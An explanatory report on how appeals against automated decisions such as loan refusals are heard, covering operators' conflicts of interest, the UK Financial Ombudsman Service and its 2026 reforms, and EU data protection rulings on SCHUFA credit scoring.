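# Independent appeals against automated decisions: who should hear them when the operator has a conflict of interest

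## Appeals against automated decisions and the operator's conflict of interest

A person who appeals against an automated decision asks someone to reconsider a decision that a computer system made about her, or that an employee made by following the system's output. Banks, insurers, online platforms and public agencies make large numbers of these decisions, including whether to lend, whether to pay a claim, whether to remove a post, and who owes money to the state. Some of the systems use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data, and others apply fixed rules that a programmer wrote. The organisation that made the decision usually hears the first complaint, and in some countries and industries an outside body can hear a second.

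In a typical case, a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website. The bank's software reads her income, her debts and her file at a credit bureau (a company that collects records of how people repay) and computes a score of 0.73. The bank lends at 0.80 and above, so it refuses her within seconds, and its notice cites a short credit history and too much debt for her income. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) uses an applicant in this position to show how little a notice achieves, since she knows why the bank refused her but cannot check whether it was right.

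Suppose the debt figure includes a loan she has already repaid. She complains to the bank, and an employee reopens her application, finds the same file and score, and confirms the refusal. If an outside body exists, she can then appeal to it. A caseworker asks the bank for the data it used and the rule it applied, hears her account and decides the case. If she wins, the bank may have to reassess her application, correct its record or pay compensation, or the body may only recommend that it do so.

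The bank in this story is the operator, the organisation that uses the system to decide about people. The developer is the organisation that builds the system or model. A large bank may be both, while a small one often buys its scoring from a supplier, so the employee who answers the complaint may know little about how the score is produced. An operator that buys or automates a decision is still responsible for it. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Lufthansa's fares rose by up to 30 percent after the airline Air Berlin went bankrupt, and how Lufthansa told the German competition authority that its pricing algorithm had acted autonomously. The authority gave that argument no weight and cleared Lufthansa on other grounds.

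Recourse means any way for an affected person to have a decision reconsidered and put right. The operator may reconsider its own decision (internal review), or an outside body may do so (external review). The host is the body that receives and decides the appeal. The bank's complaints team hosts the first appeal, and a regulator, tribunal, private panel or ombudsman (an independent official or office that investigates complaints, usually free of charge) may host the next.

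Individual appeals are one way to police automated decisions. Regulators can also oversee whole systems, for instance by requiring audits before anyone complains. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) found that American proposals focused on such system-wide measures. They argued for adding an individual right to contest, modelled on due process, the legal principle that nobody should lose something important without a fair hearing.

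### Recourse and "algorithmic recourse"

Machine-learning researchers use the word recourse more narrowly. In one of its definitions, *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) describes it as a person's ability to get a desired outcome from a fixed model. According to the survey, a refused borrower has recourse once she knows why the lender refused her and what she could do to get the loan later. Recourse software might tell the woman with the score of 0.73 to pay off a debt and apply again. It takes the deployed system as given, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) warns that such generic advice shifts the burden of change onto individuals. The advice doesn't help someone who has already repaid the debt.

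In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) distinguish algorithmic recourse, which presumes that the decision is valid, from contesting a decision, which presumes that it may be wrong. They also define "wrong" precisely. For a loan, let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. Nobody can observe y in advance, so the lender picks a threshold t and aims to lend when p(x), the true probability of repayment for someone with features x, is above t. In practice the lender knows neither p nor x, so it lends when q(z) is above t, where q is a model's estimate of p and z is the features as recorded in the lender's database.

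A refusal can therefore fail in two ways. It can break the lender's own rule, because p(x) is above t while q(z) is not. The repaid loan may cause this error, since it makes z differ from x. Or the refusal can follow the rule but misjudge someone who would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a lender to reverse a refusal by its own standards: false recorded facts, overlooked facts that would outweigh the rest, and disagreement about the applicant among equally well-supported models. Standard explanation tools provide weaker evidence. If one showed that asking for a larger loan would have raised the woman's chances, the odd result would suggest a fault in the model near her case, but it would not establish that her refusal was wrong.

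### Why operators judge their own systems badly

Rory Van Loo, an American law professor, describes large companies as private courthouses. He notes that few consumer disputes reach arbitration, whereas customer service departments such as Apple's handle hundreds of millions a year, and that companies guard these processes as trade secrets (Van Loo, 2016, *The Corporation as Courthouse*). In *Federal Rules of Platform Procedure*, Van Loo (2020) extends the comparison to Amazon, Airbnb, Facebook and Google, which write the rules, enforce them and judge disputes about them.

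An operator that hears appeals against its own automated decisions has a stake in the outcome. A bank that upholds a rejected loan applicant's complaint takes on a borrower whom its own model rates as a poor risk, and an insurer that reverses a refusal has to pay the claim.

Admitting an error may cost the operator more in other cases than in the one under appeal. Unlike a clerk's mistake in one file, a software fault affects every file with the same feature. If the bank's system counts repaid loans as open whenever the earlier lender reported late, and this has led to 2,000 refusals, admitting the fault to one complainant exposes the bank to claims over all 2,000. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on American government systems, describes this as an advantage, because one challenge can uncover systemic errors and save money in the long run. But a complaints manager with an annual budget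 may well see it as a reason to call the case a one-off.

Even an honest internal reviewer may miss an error, because people tend to trust a machine's output too much (automation bias) and the reviewer often starts from the same file and the same score. In *Dennis v. BEH-1*, a lawsuit over a credit report, a check repeated the original mistake. The credit bureau Experian had listed a landlord's debt claim against Jason Dennis as successful, although the court's final entry recorded a dismissal. After Dennis complained, Experian's contractor fetched the final court document and reported that the listing was accurate. Experian relied on that report even though it had the document itself. An American appeals court found that Experian had fallen far short of reasonable diligence. The error was clerical and involved no machine learning, but a reviewer who reruns a score on the same bad data makes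 the same mistake. Workload adds to the problem. A former Amazon employee told Van Loo that the company appraised the staff who handled disputes by how many cases they completed.

The operator also holds the evidence, and Freiesleben and colleagues observe that it has little incentive to hand over material that could defeat its own decision. Stewart coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. Complainants won 101 of the 109 ended cases in which they obtained at least some evidence about the system, and 1 of the 11 in which they obtained none. Stewart treats this gap as a sign of where challenges fail. It does not show how much access to evidence would help other complainants, because lawyers choose which cases to bring and a single researcher did the coding.

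### The case for internal review

How fairly an operator judges appeals depends on who bears the loss. Under a 1974 American law, a credit card company must investigate when a customer disputes a charge, and Van Loo cites estimates that customers win 80 to 90 percent of the time. He attributes this partly to the company's legal incentive to side with the customer, which spares it an investigation. The merchant pays the refund. Credit bureaus have less reason to please people who complain, because nobody can opt out of having a credit file, and one study found material errors in 25 percent of files. A bank that has refused a loan is in a worse position to judge than either, because it is a party to the dispute.

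Internal review nevertheless has merits. The operator can correct a record or reverse a decision the same day, without explaining its system to an outsider. It knows which data feeds break and which rules produce odd results. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) studied 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on ethical principles for AI. Respondents saw internal review as practical because the organisation that uses a system is probably best placed to reverse its decisions. Adobe warned that a duty to provide internal review could be a heavy burden on small businesses. Others wanted an independent reviewer, and some pointed out that courts, the most familiar independent reviewers, are expensive and slow. Most submissions came from universities and the private sector, so the study shows which arguments were made but not how widely the public shares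 them.

The Law Council of Australia proposed that disputes with private companies go first to internal dispute resolution and then to an independent regulator. Van Loo would also require people to exhaust a platform's own procedures before they appeal outside. This order makes sense if the first stage is quick and ends in a clear answer. A slow or vague first stage wears people out before they reach anyone independent. An appeals process also carries a political risk. Lyons and colleagues, citing the AI Now Institute, a research group, report that governments have used the existence of such a process as a reason to resist wider reform.

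### Seven questions about an external host

Moving appeals outside the operator does not by itself remove the conflict of interest. How much of the conflict remains depends on seven design choices.

1. Who appoints the host? An operator that picks the adjudicators can pick sympathetic ones. Van Loo would deny platforms control over the choice, and suggests that users, a regulator and the platforms could each select some of the judges.

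2. Who pays? The money can come from taxes, from a levy on the industry or from a case fee, a charge that the operator pays to the host for each appeal. Van Loo suggests a levy in proportion to each company's share of industry revenue. A host that lives on case fees gains from attracting complaints, and a host that operators are free to abandon gains from pleasing them.

3. Who may complain? A host may admit only the person affected, or also groups and representatives. Many of the people whom automated decisions hurt lack the time or knowledge to complain, and one refused applicant cannot see whether the system treats a whole group worse. Some Australian submissions therefore asked for class actions and for lawyers or public bodies to act on others' behalf.

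4. What evidence can it demand? Aler Tubella and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs the inputs, the relevant circumstances at the time and the version of the model that ran then, because a system that keeps learning may since have changed. Stewart proposes letting affected people alter the inputs and see whether the result changes, which tests a system without opening it up. Some hosts can also issue a default decision, a ruling for the complainant made because the operator did not supply the material needed to judge the case.

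5. What standard does it apply? The host may ask whether the operator followed its own rules, whether those rules meet some outside norm, or what it would have decided itself. Kaminski and Urban sort systems for contesting decisions along two axes, one running from precise rules to open standards and the other from an emphasis on procedure to substantive rights. The burden on the complainant matters too. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes evidence sufficient to start a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision. A host that demands the stronger evidence at the door will turn away people who could have obtained it only through the review.

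6. Do its rulings bind? A binding decision is one that the operator has a legal obligation to carry out. A host without that power depends on publicity and goodwill, and can end up where one of Stewart's examples does, with a credit bureau that admits an error and leaves the record as it was.

7. Do its rulings reach other people with the same problem? A systemic remedy corrects the fault for everyone it affected, including those who never appealed. In Australia's Robodebt affair, Lyons and colleagues note, a tribunal overturned individual welfare debts that an automated data-matching system had raised, and the system stayed in use.

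### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of decided appeals in which the host disagrees with the operator. It is often the only published figure about a system's mistakes, but it is easy to misread because people who appeal are not a random sample of those subject to the system's decisions.

The share of appeals that succeed can differ widely from the share of decisions that are wrong. Suppose a bank refuses 100,000 applicants and 5 percent of the refusals are wrong. If 10 percent of the wrongly refused appeal, and 1 percent of the rightly refused, the host receives 500 good appeals and 950 bad ones. A host that never errs then overturns 500 of 1,450 refusals, or 34 percent. If the bank quietly settles 400 of the good appeals before the host rules, the overturn rate drops to 100 in 1,050, just under 10 percent, although the software is as faulty as before.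 In general, if e is the share of wrong decisions, and a and b are the rates at which wrongly and rightly treated people appeal, an infallible host's overturn rate without settlements is ea / (ea + (1 − e)b), which equals e only when a and b are the same.

Appealed decisions may not be representative of all decisions, so the success rate of appeals can overstate or understate how often the operator is wrong. People with a strong case have more reason to appeal, but people who believe that computers are objective may never suspect a mistake, and others give up along the way. In a survey of 519 social media users that Lyons and colleagues describe, 230 had appealed against a moderation decision, and many of them had struggled with the process. The host's rules also affect the success rate, since default decisions raise it regardless of the merits. Incentives can affect it too. Customers win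 80 to 90 percent of credit card disputes, which reflects the card companies' wish to avoid investigations as well as the number of bad charges.

Overturned decisions can show the minimum error rate. If the host was right to reverse each one, 500 reversals among 100,000 refusals mean that at least 0.5% of the refusals were wrong. Estimating the full rate requires a fresh review of a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody challenged. Van Loo suggests choosing a portion of appeal petitions at random for a hearing. That would stop a host from choosing which cases are heard, but the sample would still include only people who had appealed.

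## The UK Financial Ombudsman Service

In the United Kingdom, customers can take complaints about financial firms' automated decisions to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Parliament created it under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 to settle individual disputes between financial firms and their customers without the cost and formality of a court. It hears complaints about banks, lenders, insurers, investment firms and credit bureaus, and it is free for customers, including small businesses. Complaints about software follow the same procedure as complaints about staff.

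The scheme is compulsory for firms under the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, so a bank that often loses cannot take its disputes to a body more likely to rule in its favour.

### From complaint to binding decision

The firm gets the first chance to answer a complaint, and normally has eight weeks, or 15 business days if the complaint concerns a payment. If it misses the deadline, the customer can go straight to the Service. If it rejects the complaint, the customer normally has six months to go to the Service. The firm's deadline is useful in disputes about software, because a bank that needs an explanation from its supplier might otherwise leave the complaint open for a year.

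At the Service, an investigator collects evidence from both sides and writes an initial assessment. The case ends there if both accept it. If either objects, an ombudsman looks at the complaint afresh and issues a final decision, which binds the firm if the customer accepts it. If the customer rejects it, the decision has no effect and the customer can still sue. The firm can ask a court to review whether the ombudsman acted lawfully, but it cannot appeal on the ground that the ombudsman reached the wrong answer.

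Since 1 April 2026, an ombudsman has been able to order a firm to pay up to £455,000 for actions on or after 1 April 2019 and up to £205,000 for earlier ones, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. Few refused borrowers will receive awards close to either limit. The ombudsman's power to order other remedies, such as correcting a credit file or reconsidering an application, is more useful to them.

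The Service reported that it closed almost half of its cases within three months in the financial year 2025/26 (*Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, 2026), but even three months is a long wait for someone without a current account.

### Who pays, and who appoints

The Service's income comes mainly from the firms it judges. In *Our 2026/27 Plans and Budget* (2026), the Service set a compulsory levy totalling £86 million on the firms under its jurisdiction and a case fee of £680, which a firm pays whether it wins or loses. Each firm has a yearly fee allowance of £2,000, which replaced three free cases and covers slightly fewer than three. The Service expects an average case to cost £991, so the fee covers just over two-thirds of the cost.

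Professional representatives, the claims management companies and law firms that bring complaints for customers, also pay the Service. They take up to 30 percent of any compensation. The Service charges them £80 if the customer wins and £260 if the financial firm wins. In these cases the financial firm pays £680 if it loses and £500 if it wins, so the Service receives £760 either way and has no financial stake in who wins. But it earns more when it handles more cases, and financial firms have a reason to settle small claims before the fee falls due. From 2027/28 the Service hopes to charge less for complaints that end early, if the FCA approves.

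Firms do not choose the people in charge either. The FCA's board appointed the current chair, Liam Coleman, in October 2026 with the Treasury's approval, according to the FCA's *Liam Coleman appointed as chair of the Financial Ombudsman Service* (2026).

### Fewer complaints since April 2025

The charge on representatives began in April 2025. In its first year they paid £250 for each case after their first ten, according to City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul* (2026). Complaints to the Service fell by 30 percent that year, from 305,700 to 214,600, though the fall was very uneven across products.

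| Product | 2024/25 | 2025/26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire purchase (motor) | 76,200 | 37,700 | −38,500 |
| Credit cards | 60,400 | 22,800 | −37,600 |
| Current accounts | 36,200 | 32,900 | −3,300 |
| Car or motorcycle insurance | 14,100 | 13,400 | −700 |
| Electronic money | 9,100 | 8,900 | −200 |
| All complaints | 305,700 | 214,600 | −91,100 |

Car finance and credit cards account for 84 percent of the fall. Many of the car finance complaints were about commission that lenders had paid to dealers, not about algorithms. The FCA had paused firms' handling of some of these complaints in January 2024 and was preparing a compensation scheme, which gave customers a reason to wait. This explains less well why complaints about irresponsible or unaffordable credit card lending dropped from 49,400 to 8,800. The new charge could account for much of that drop if representatives had brought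 most of those complaints.

The timing only partly supports the idea that the charge reduced complaints. The Service received 68,000 complaints in the first three months after the charge began, about as many as in the last quarter of 2024. Complaints fell to 46,300 in the next quarter (Financial Ombudsman Service, 2025). Representatives may have needed a few months to adjust, or the wave of car finance claims may have passed; the Service gives both reasons. The share of cases that representatives withdrew or abandoned also fell, from 35 to 18 percent, as one would expect if the charge had deterred weak claims. But no comparable group of representatives was exempt from the charge, so the figures cannot separate the two causes.

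The Service does not expect the lull to last. It received 110,500 complaints between April and September 2026, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS received 3,600 pension complaints between April and September* (2026). At that rate, it would receive about 221,000 over the full year, above the 199,000 it had budgeted for. It forecasts 273,100 for 2027/28, according to Professional Adviser's *FOS expects 273,100 complaints in 2027/28* (2026).

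The uphold rate, the Service's term for the overturn rate, has also fallen, from 34 percent in 2024/25 to 30 percent in 2025/26. The Service's *Quarterly complaints data Q1 2026/27* (2026) reports a rate of 26 percent for April to June 2026. The Service attributes such changes to the mix of cases it is closing. The rate covers scams, pensions and car valuations together and does not show decisions made by lending or fraud software separately.

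### A refused loan and a blocked payment

If the woman complains that her bank counted a loan she had already repaid, the investigator would want the data from her application, her credit file as it stood that day, the score, the threshold and any reasons the system recorded. The 2000 Act allows an ombudsman to require documents and information from either party, and a court can treat a refusal as contempt. Under the FCA's rules, an ombudsman may also decide the case on the material supplied and count a firm's failure to provide requested information against it. This is milder than a default decision because the ombudsman still weighs the rest of the file.

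The ombudsman can demand documents only from the parties to the complaint. If the bank bought its score from a supplier, the ombudsman has to ask the bank how the score was calculated, and the bank may not have that information.

The ombudsman decides each complaint by what they consider "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances of the case". This test concerns how the lender treated the customer, and the model's accuracy is at most evidence of that. The Service is well placed to catch a refusal that breaks the lender's own rule, since a letter confirming repayment, for example, can show that the lender's record was false. It can do much less for someone the rule misjudges. Lenders may choose how much risk to take, so an ombudsman has little basis for ruling that a cutoff of 0.80 should have been 0.70.

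The ombudsman would therefore probably tell the bank to correct the record, reassess the application and compensate her for the trouble caused. The bank could then score her at 0.79 and legitimately refuse her again. A score that disadvantaged her because of her sex or ethnicity would be unfair however well it predicted repayment, but the ombudsman can seldom detect this from a single file.

Fraud software shows even more clearly why accuracy cannot settle a complaint. A bank might screen a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. If its software stops 900 of the frauds and 0.5 percent of the genuine payments, it classifies 99.5 percent of all payments correctly. But it also blocks 4,995 genuine payments, which are more than five in six of those it stops. An ombudsman could accept that this is a good system and still uphold a complaint about one of the 4,995. The decision would depend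 on how soon an employee reviewed the payment, whether the bank told the customer what to send, and whether she missed her rent while she waited.

A bank can also face complaints for letting a payment through. Of the 32,900 complaints about current accounts in 2025/26, 18,900 concerned fraud and scams, and some customers argue that the bank should have stopped their payment. A bank that loosens its fraud rules to avoid complaints about blocks may therefore attract complaints about fraud losses.

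Banks have good reasons to keep fraud rules secret, and money laundering law can forbid a bank to tell a customer that it has reported her. An ombudsman can accept evidence in confidence and give the customer only a summary. This is an advantage of an external host, because someone independent can see the rule that blocked her without revealing it to fraudsters. But the customer cannot point out a mistake in evidence she has not seen, and has to rely on the ombudsman to notice it.

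### Why so few complaints mention AI

In February 2026 the Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) told the Mills Review that it was receiving very few complaints about firms' use of AI. The FCA had commissioned the review, a study of AI in retail finance, from Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials. The Service also cited a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which about three-quarters of UK firms were already using AI.

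A low number of complaints about AI could mean that firms make few mistakes with it, that they use it mostly in back-office work that customers never meet, or that the customers it harms do not know it played a part and so cannot complain about it. The Service's published figures sort complaints by product, so a complaint about a refused credit card appears under credit cards whether an employee, a fixed rule or a neural network refused it. Someone whose lender turns her down may also apply to another lender instead of complaining.

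A better test would have the firm state, in every case that reaches the Service, whether an automated system contributed to the decision. The Service could then compare uphold rates for cases with and without automation, although the two groups would differ in other ways.

The Service asked the FCA for much of what such a test would need. It wants firms to give both the Service and the customer a clear account of how AI contributed to an outcome. It also wants them to be able to explain how the decision fits broad rules such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Service asked, too, for clear expectations about record keeping and how a customer can reach a human being. It depends on firms' record keeping because an ombudsman can order a bank to hand over its records but cannot recover records, or an earlier version of the model,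 that the bank never kept.

The Service was also concerned about software that firms use to sort incoming complaints, for instance by judging the customer's tone. It warned that rigid or opaque systems could filter out people with complex problems or unusual vulnerabilities. Those customers might then never get far enough with the firm to learn that an outside body exists. The Service wanted the FCA to make firms show that their sorting identifies and supports vulnerable customers.

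Customers who follow bad advice from their bank's own software can complain to the Service about the bank, but they cannot use the Service if the advice came from an unregulated AI platform, such as a general chatbot. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026) reported that about 26 percent of UK adults trust general tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and that awareness of this lack of recourse is limited.

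The first of Mills's seven recommendations is to secure and adapt the boundary of what the FCA regulates. The FCA's leaders will decide whether to act on it. Mills considered the existing framework sound, but expected accountability to become harder to trace as models change and firms rely more on outside suppliers.

### Complaints written with AI

AI has so far had a more visible effect on the other side of the dispute. The Service estimated from a small early sample that AI had probably contributed to up to 35 percent of the replies it receives to its initial assessments. The estimate does not cover original complaints, and its margin of error is wide because the sample was small.

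The Service sees benefits in this. AI can help people who struggle to write, or who write in a second language, to set out their case, and it may have made some of the sampled replies better organised. Such help is also useful to a complainant facing a bank's legal department.

The Service has received submissions that cite laws and earlier ombudsman decisions that do not exist, so caseworkers have to check every citation. Some professional representatives have answered a provisional decision of six to eight pages with about 200 pages containing many errors. In some types of case, the Service found that heavy use of AI had hardened people's positions and affected how many cases went on to an ombudsman.

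The Service's budget attributes part of the rise in its cost per case, from £1,029 in 2024/25 to a forecast £1,219 in 2025/26, to the extra ombudsmen it needed for more referrals. The budget does not give the number of those referrals that involved AI. Because customers pay nothing and can now produce a long reply in minutes, the Service has few ways to discourage hopeless escalations without also discouraging good ones. So far it has published guidance warning customers that irrelevant or inaccurate material can delay their case. It also uses AI to help caseworkers get through files faster, and says that people still make the decisions.

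### The 2026 reforms

The Service's freedom to decide what is fair has brought it into conflict with the firms it judges and the government. In its *Review of the Financial Ombudsman Service*, published on 16 March 2026 after a consultation that drew 601 responses, the UK government announced that it would tie the Service's test of fairness to the FCA's rules. If a firm has met its obligations under the relevant rules, the ombudsman will have to find that it acted fairly and reasonably on that part of the complaint.

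If the ombudsman thinks a rule is ambiguous, the Service will have to ask the FCA what the rule means, and the FCA will have 30 days to respond. The Service will also have to report any issue that may affect many customers or firms. Customers will generally have ten years from the event to bring a complaint, with exceptions that the FCA will define.

These changes need an act of Parliament. Ministers introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The Financial Services and Markets Bill 2026–27* (2026), and it reached the House of Commons on 15 September. On 27 November, the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) page showed the bill at or near the Commons committee stage, in which members examine it clause by clause. It still had several stages to pass before it could become law.

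The Service can make smaller changes through its own rules. In the spring it proposed adding a registration stage to hold back complaints that are not ready to investigate, widening its grounds for dismissing cases that belong elsewhere, and no longer treating "good industry practice" as a factor in what is fair. It aimed to introduce all three changes in autumn 2026. Professional Adviser's *FOS reveals next phase of reforms* (2026) reported in August that the next phase included the registration stage and the dismissal powers.

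The new test's effect on a case about software would depend on whether a specific FCA rule covers it. If one does, such as a rule on checking that a borrower can afford a loan, a bank that followed it would win that part of the complaint. If none does, as with a simple failure to update a record, the ombudsman would judge fairness as before.

The difficult cases fall under broad duties such as the Consumer Duty. Many complaints about a model's behaviour probably belong there, because the FCA relies more on broad outcomes than on detailed rules about AI. The government accepts that such duties differ from detailed rules, and plans to take a power to exclude particular rules from the new test or treat them differently. Until it decides how to use that power, it is unclear whether a bank could defend an odd refusal by showing that its model had passed a general review under the Duty.

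The government argued in *Financial Ombudsman Service reform to deliver fast and impartial complaint resolution* that the Service had acted as a "quasi-regulator" in a small but significant minority of cases, and that the resulting uncertainty was holding back investment. Firms had complained that individual decisions were becoming standards without consultation, because FCA guidance encourages firms to take ombudsman decisions into account. Many industry respondents also wanted a right of appeal against final decisions. The government refused, saying that appeals would defeat the purpose of a quick and cheap service.

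Some consumer groups doubted that the existing test caused enough harm to justify replacing it. They valued the ombudsman's freedom to fit a decision to the person, and feared that interpreting complex rules precisely would slow cases down. Others pointed out that firms know the rules far better than customers and would be quicker to spot a question worth sending to the FCA. In the House of Lords, Lord Sikka objected that ombudsmen would have to find for firms that had "ticked the right boxes", according to Parallel Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL] Debate*.

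The government replied that ombudsmen will still examine all the circumstances to establish whether a firm met its obligations. That is a fair answer where a firm's conduct is in dispute, but it does not help a customer whose bank followed every rule and still treated her badly. Until now, the ombudsman has had the discretion to rule in such a customer's favour.

The reform also changes how one ruling on an automated decision might help other people. Suppose the woman's complaint exposes the fault behind all 2,000 refusals. Her decision binds the bank only in her own case, and the government stresses that individual decisions set no precedent. At present the bank has some reason to apply the ruling to the other 1,999, because it can expect the Service to decide the next complaint the same way. Under the reform, help for the others would come mainly through the FCA, which the Service would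 have to alert if it thought the issue had wider implications. Unlike an ombudsman, the FCA can investigate a whole system and set up a compensation scheme for people who never complained.

But that route can be slow. The Service expected to have about 92,900 car finance commission cases waiting at the end of 2025/26, more than two years after the FCA's pause began. The Bill would also let the FCA pause complaints already with the Service, and would return unresolved ones to the firm once a scheme covers them. The firm would then judge those cases on terms the FCA helped set, and the customer could go back to the Service only to complain about how the firm had applied those terms.

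The government also asked whether the Service should become a subsidiary of the FCA. It dropped the idea because most respondents opposed it and both firms and consumer groups feared for the Service's independence. The government will instead appoint the Service's chair and approve the choice of chief ombudsman, who will become responsible for every decision. Ministers already appoint the FCA's chair and chief executive, and the change gives banks no say over who judges them. But it brings the Service closer to a government that has promoted these reforms as a way to attract investment in the firms the Service judges.

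## Data protection authorities and the SCHUFA credit score

In the European Union, a refused borrower can also complain to a data protection authority, the public regulator that enforces data protection law. The authority considers whether the bank, or the company that scored her, handled her personal data lawfully. This is narrower than the UK ombudsman's question of whether the bank treated its customer fairly. The data protection rules come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018.

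In Germany, each state's data protection authority supervises the credit bureaus based there. SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau, is based in Wiesbaden, so complaints about it go to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse. The state parliament elects the commissioner, public money funds the office, and filing a complaint is free. SCHUFA and the banks have no say over who judges them, and the office earns nothing by attracting complaints.

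### What the GDPR offers a refused borrower

Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The reviewer is normally one of the organisation's own employees, so Article 22 by itself guarantees no more than internal review.

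Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". A company can therefore avoid giving this explanation by showing that it made no automated decision.

Article 77 provides external review by letting anyone complain to an authority that an organisation has broken the GDPR in handling their data. The authority can demand documents and access to computer systems, order the organisation to correct data or answer a request, and ban a use of data. It can also impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have fined public bodies too, as the Dutch authority did in the childcare benefits affair. Under Article 78, the complainant can challenge the authority's decision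 in court, or sue if the authority gives her no news for three months.

None of these articles lets an authority award the borrower damages or order a bank to lend to her. She has to seek damages from a court. If SCHUFA's file showed her repaid loan as open, the authority could order SCHUFA to correct it, and the bank could then score her again. If the file was right but the score was a poor predictor of whether she would repay, the authority could obtain an explanation or stop an unlawful use of the score, but she might still not get a loan.

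### A refusal in July 2018

The best-known complaint about a credit score came from a woman who applied in July 2018 for a €5,000 EasyCredit loan from the German lender TeamBank. TeamBank requested her score from SCHUFA, which returned 85.96 percent. TeamBank classed this as "significantly increased to high risk", according to the news site PPC Land, and refused the loan. SCHUFA had no record of missed payments, and she had kept up with her mortgage.

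A SCHUFA score of this kind estimated the probability that a borrower would pay as agreed. If the estimate was accurate, about 86 of every 100 applicants with her score would have repaid. A lender may have a sound business reason to refuse all 100, because one default on €5,000 can wipe out the interest from many good loans. But most of the people it refuses would then have repaid, even though the score is accurate for the group, and no applicant can prove that she is one of them.

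SCHUFA developed the scorecard and TeamBank operated it, though TeamBank had also contributed to the product. The scorecard existed only for EasyCredit, drew on TeamBank's past losses and gave harsher predictions than SCHUFA's standard score for banks. It compared applicants with past borrowers who shared their characteristics, a statistical method that long predates current AI.

In August 2018 the woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. SCHUFA listed the kinds of data it generally uses, pointed to its website and refused to reveal its formulas, which it treated as business secrets. She complained to the Hessian authority in October, and it rejected the complaint in June 2020. The authority considered the general information sufficient and accepted that if SCHUFA disclosed the weights, it would lose an advantage it had built up over decades of statistical work.

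She sued the authority in the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden in July 2020. The authority, which was supposed to judge SCHUFA's answer, was now defending it in court. In October 2021 the judges paused the case and asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a credit bureau that only calculates a score makes an automated decision.

### When the score is the decision

According to Stiftung Datenschutz (2024), a German data protection foundation, SCHUFA argued that it only passed information to lenders and that the lenders made the decisions. In slides on the case, the lawyer Blasek (2025) describes the resulting gap in protection. The bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA did not have to explain a decision it said the bank had made.

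The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract with the person. The lawyer Helbing notes in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* that, under this ruling, Article 22 works as a prohibition in principle, so a person need not object before the protection applies. Helbing also notes that a company's legitimate interests, the legal ground businesses often rely on when they process data without consent, cannot justify an automated decision.

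The ruling in C-634/21 matters for external review because it means the company that calculated the score has its own duties to the person, which a data protection authority can enforce directly. The UK ombudsman, by contrast, has to rely on what the bank knows about its supplier's score.

But the ruling does not apply to every developer. SCHUFA processed the applicant's data itself and sent the lender a result about her. A firm that sells a model for the bank to run on its own computers probably does not make the decision in this sense, because it never handles the applicant's data. The bank would be solely responsible, and it might struggle to explain a model it had bought.

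The ruling also depends on how heavily the lender relied on the score, something borrowers cannot see. A lender that weighs income, savings and collateral alongside the score can argue that the score did not decide the outcome. If that is correct, the bureau owes no explanation under Article 15(1)(h). This gives lenders a reason to involve people in their decisions, which may help borrowers, but also a reason to document human involvement that changes very little.

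### Court review of the authority

On the same day, the Court of Justice ruled on two other cases from Wiesbaden, C-26/22 and C-64/22, which also concerned SCHUFA and the Hessian authority but not scoring. Two people who had been through insolvency wanted SCHUFA to delete the record that a court had released them from their remaining debts. The public register deletes such entries after six months, but SCHUFA kept them for three years. The authority had refused to act for either person.

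The authority argued that a complaint under Article 77 resembled a petition, so a court could check only whether the authority had handled it properly and told the complainant the result. The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that an authority's legally binding decision on a complaint is open to full judicial review. Judges can therefore examine for themselves whether the company broke the law. The authority keeps some discretion over how to respond, but it must remedy any infringement it finds.

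The Court held that a credit bureau may not keep such data for longer than the public register does. *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas, 2026) reports that SCHUFA has since adopted the register's six-month retention period.

Full review allows a court to correct mistakes made by the body that hears appeals. Under the authority's view of its role, the refused EasyCredit applicant could have won in court only if the authority had ignored her or investigated carelessly. It had done neither, but it had misread the law, and only a court free to decide the legal question afresh could correct that. The UK ombudsman's decisions are not open to a comparable appeal on the merits.

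### How much SCHUFA has to explain

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that the bureau had to describe to her, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would meet this requirement, but it could be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

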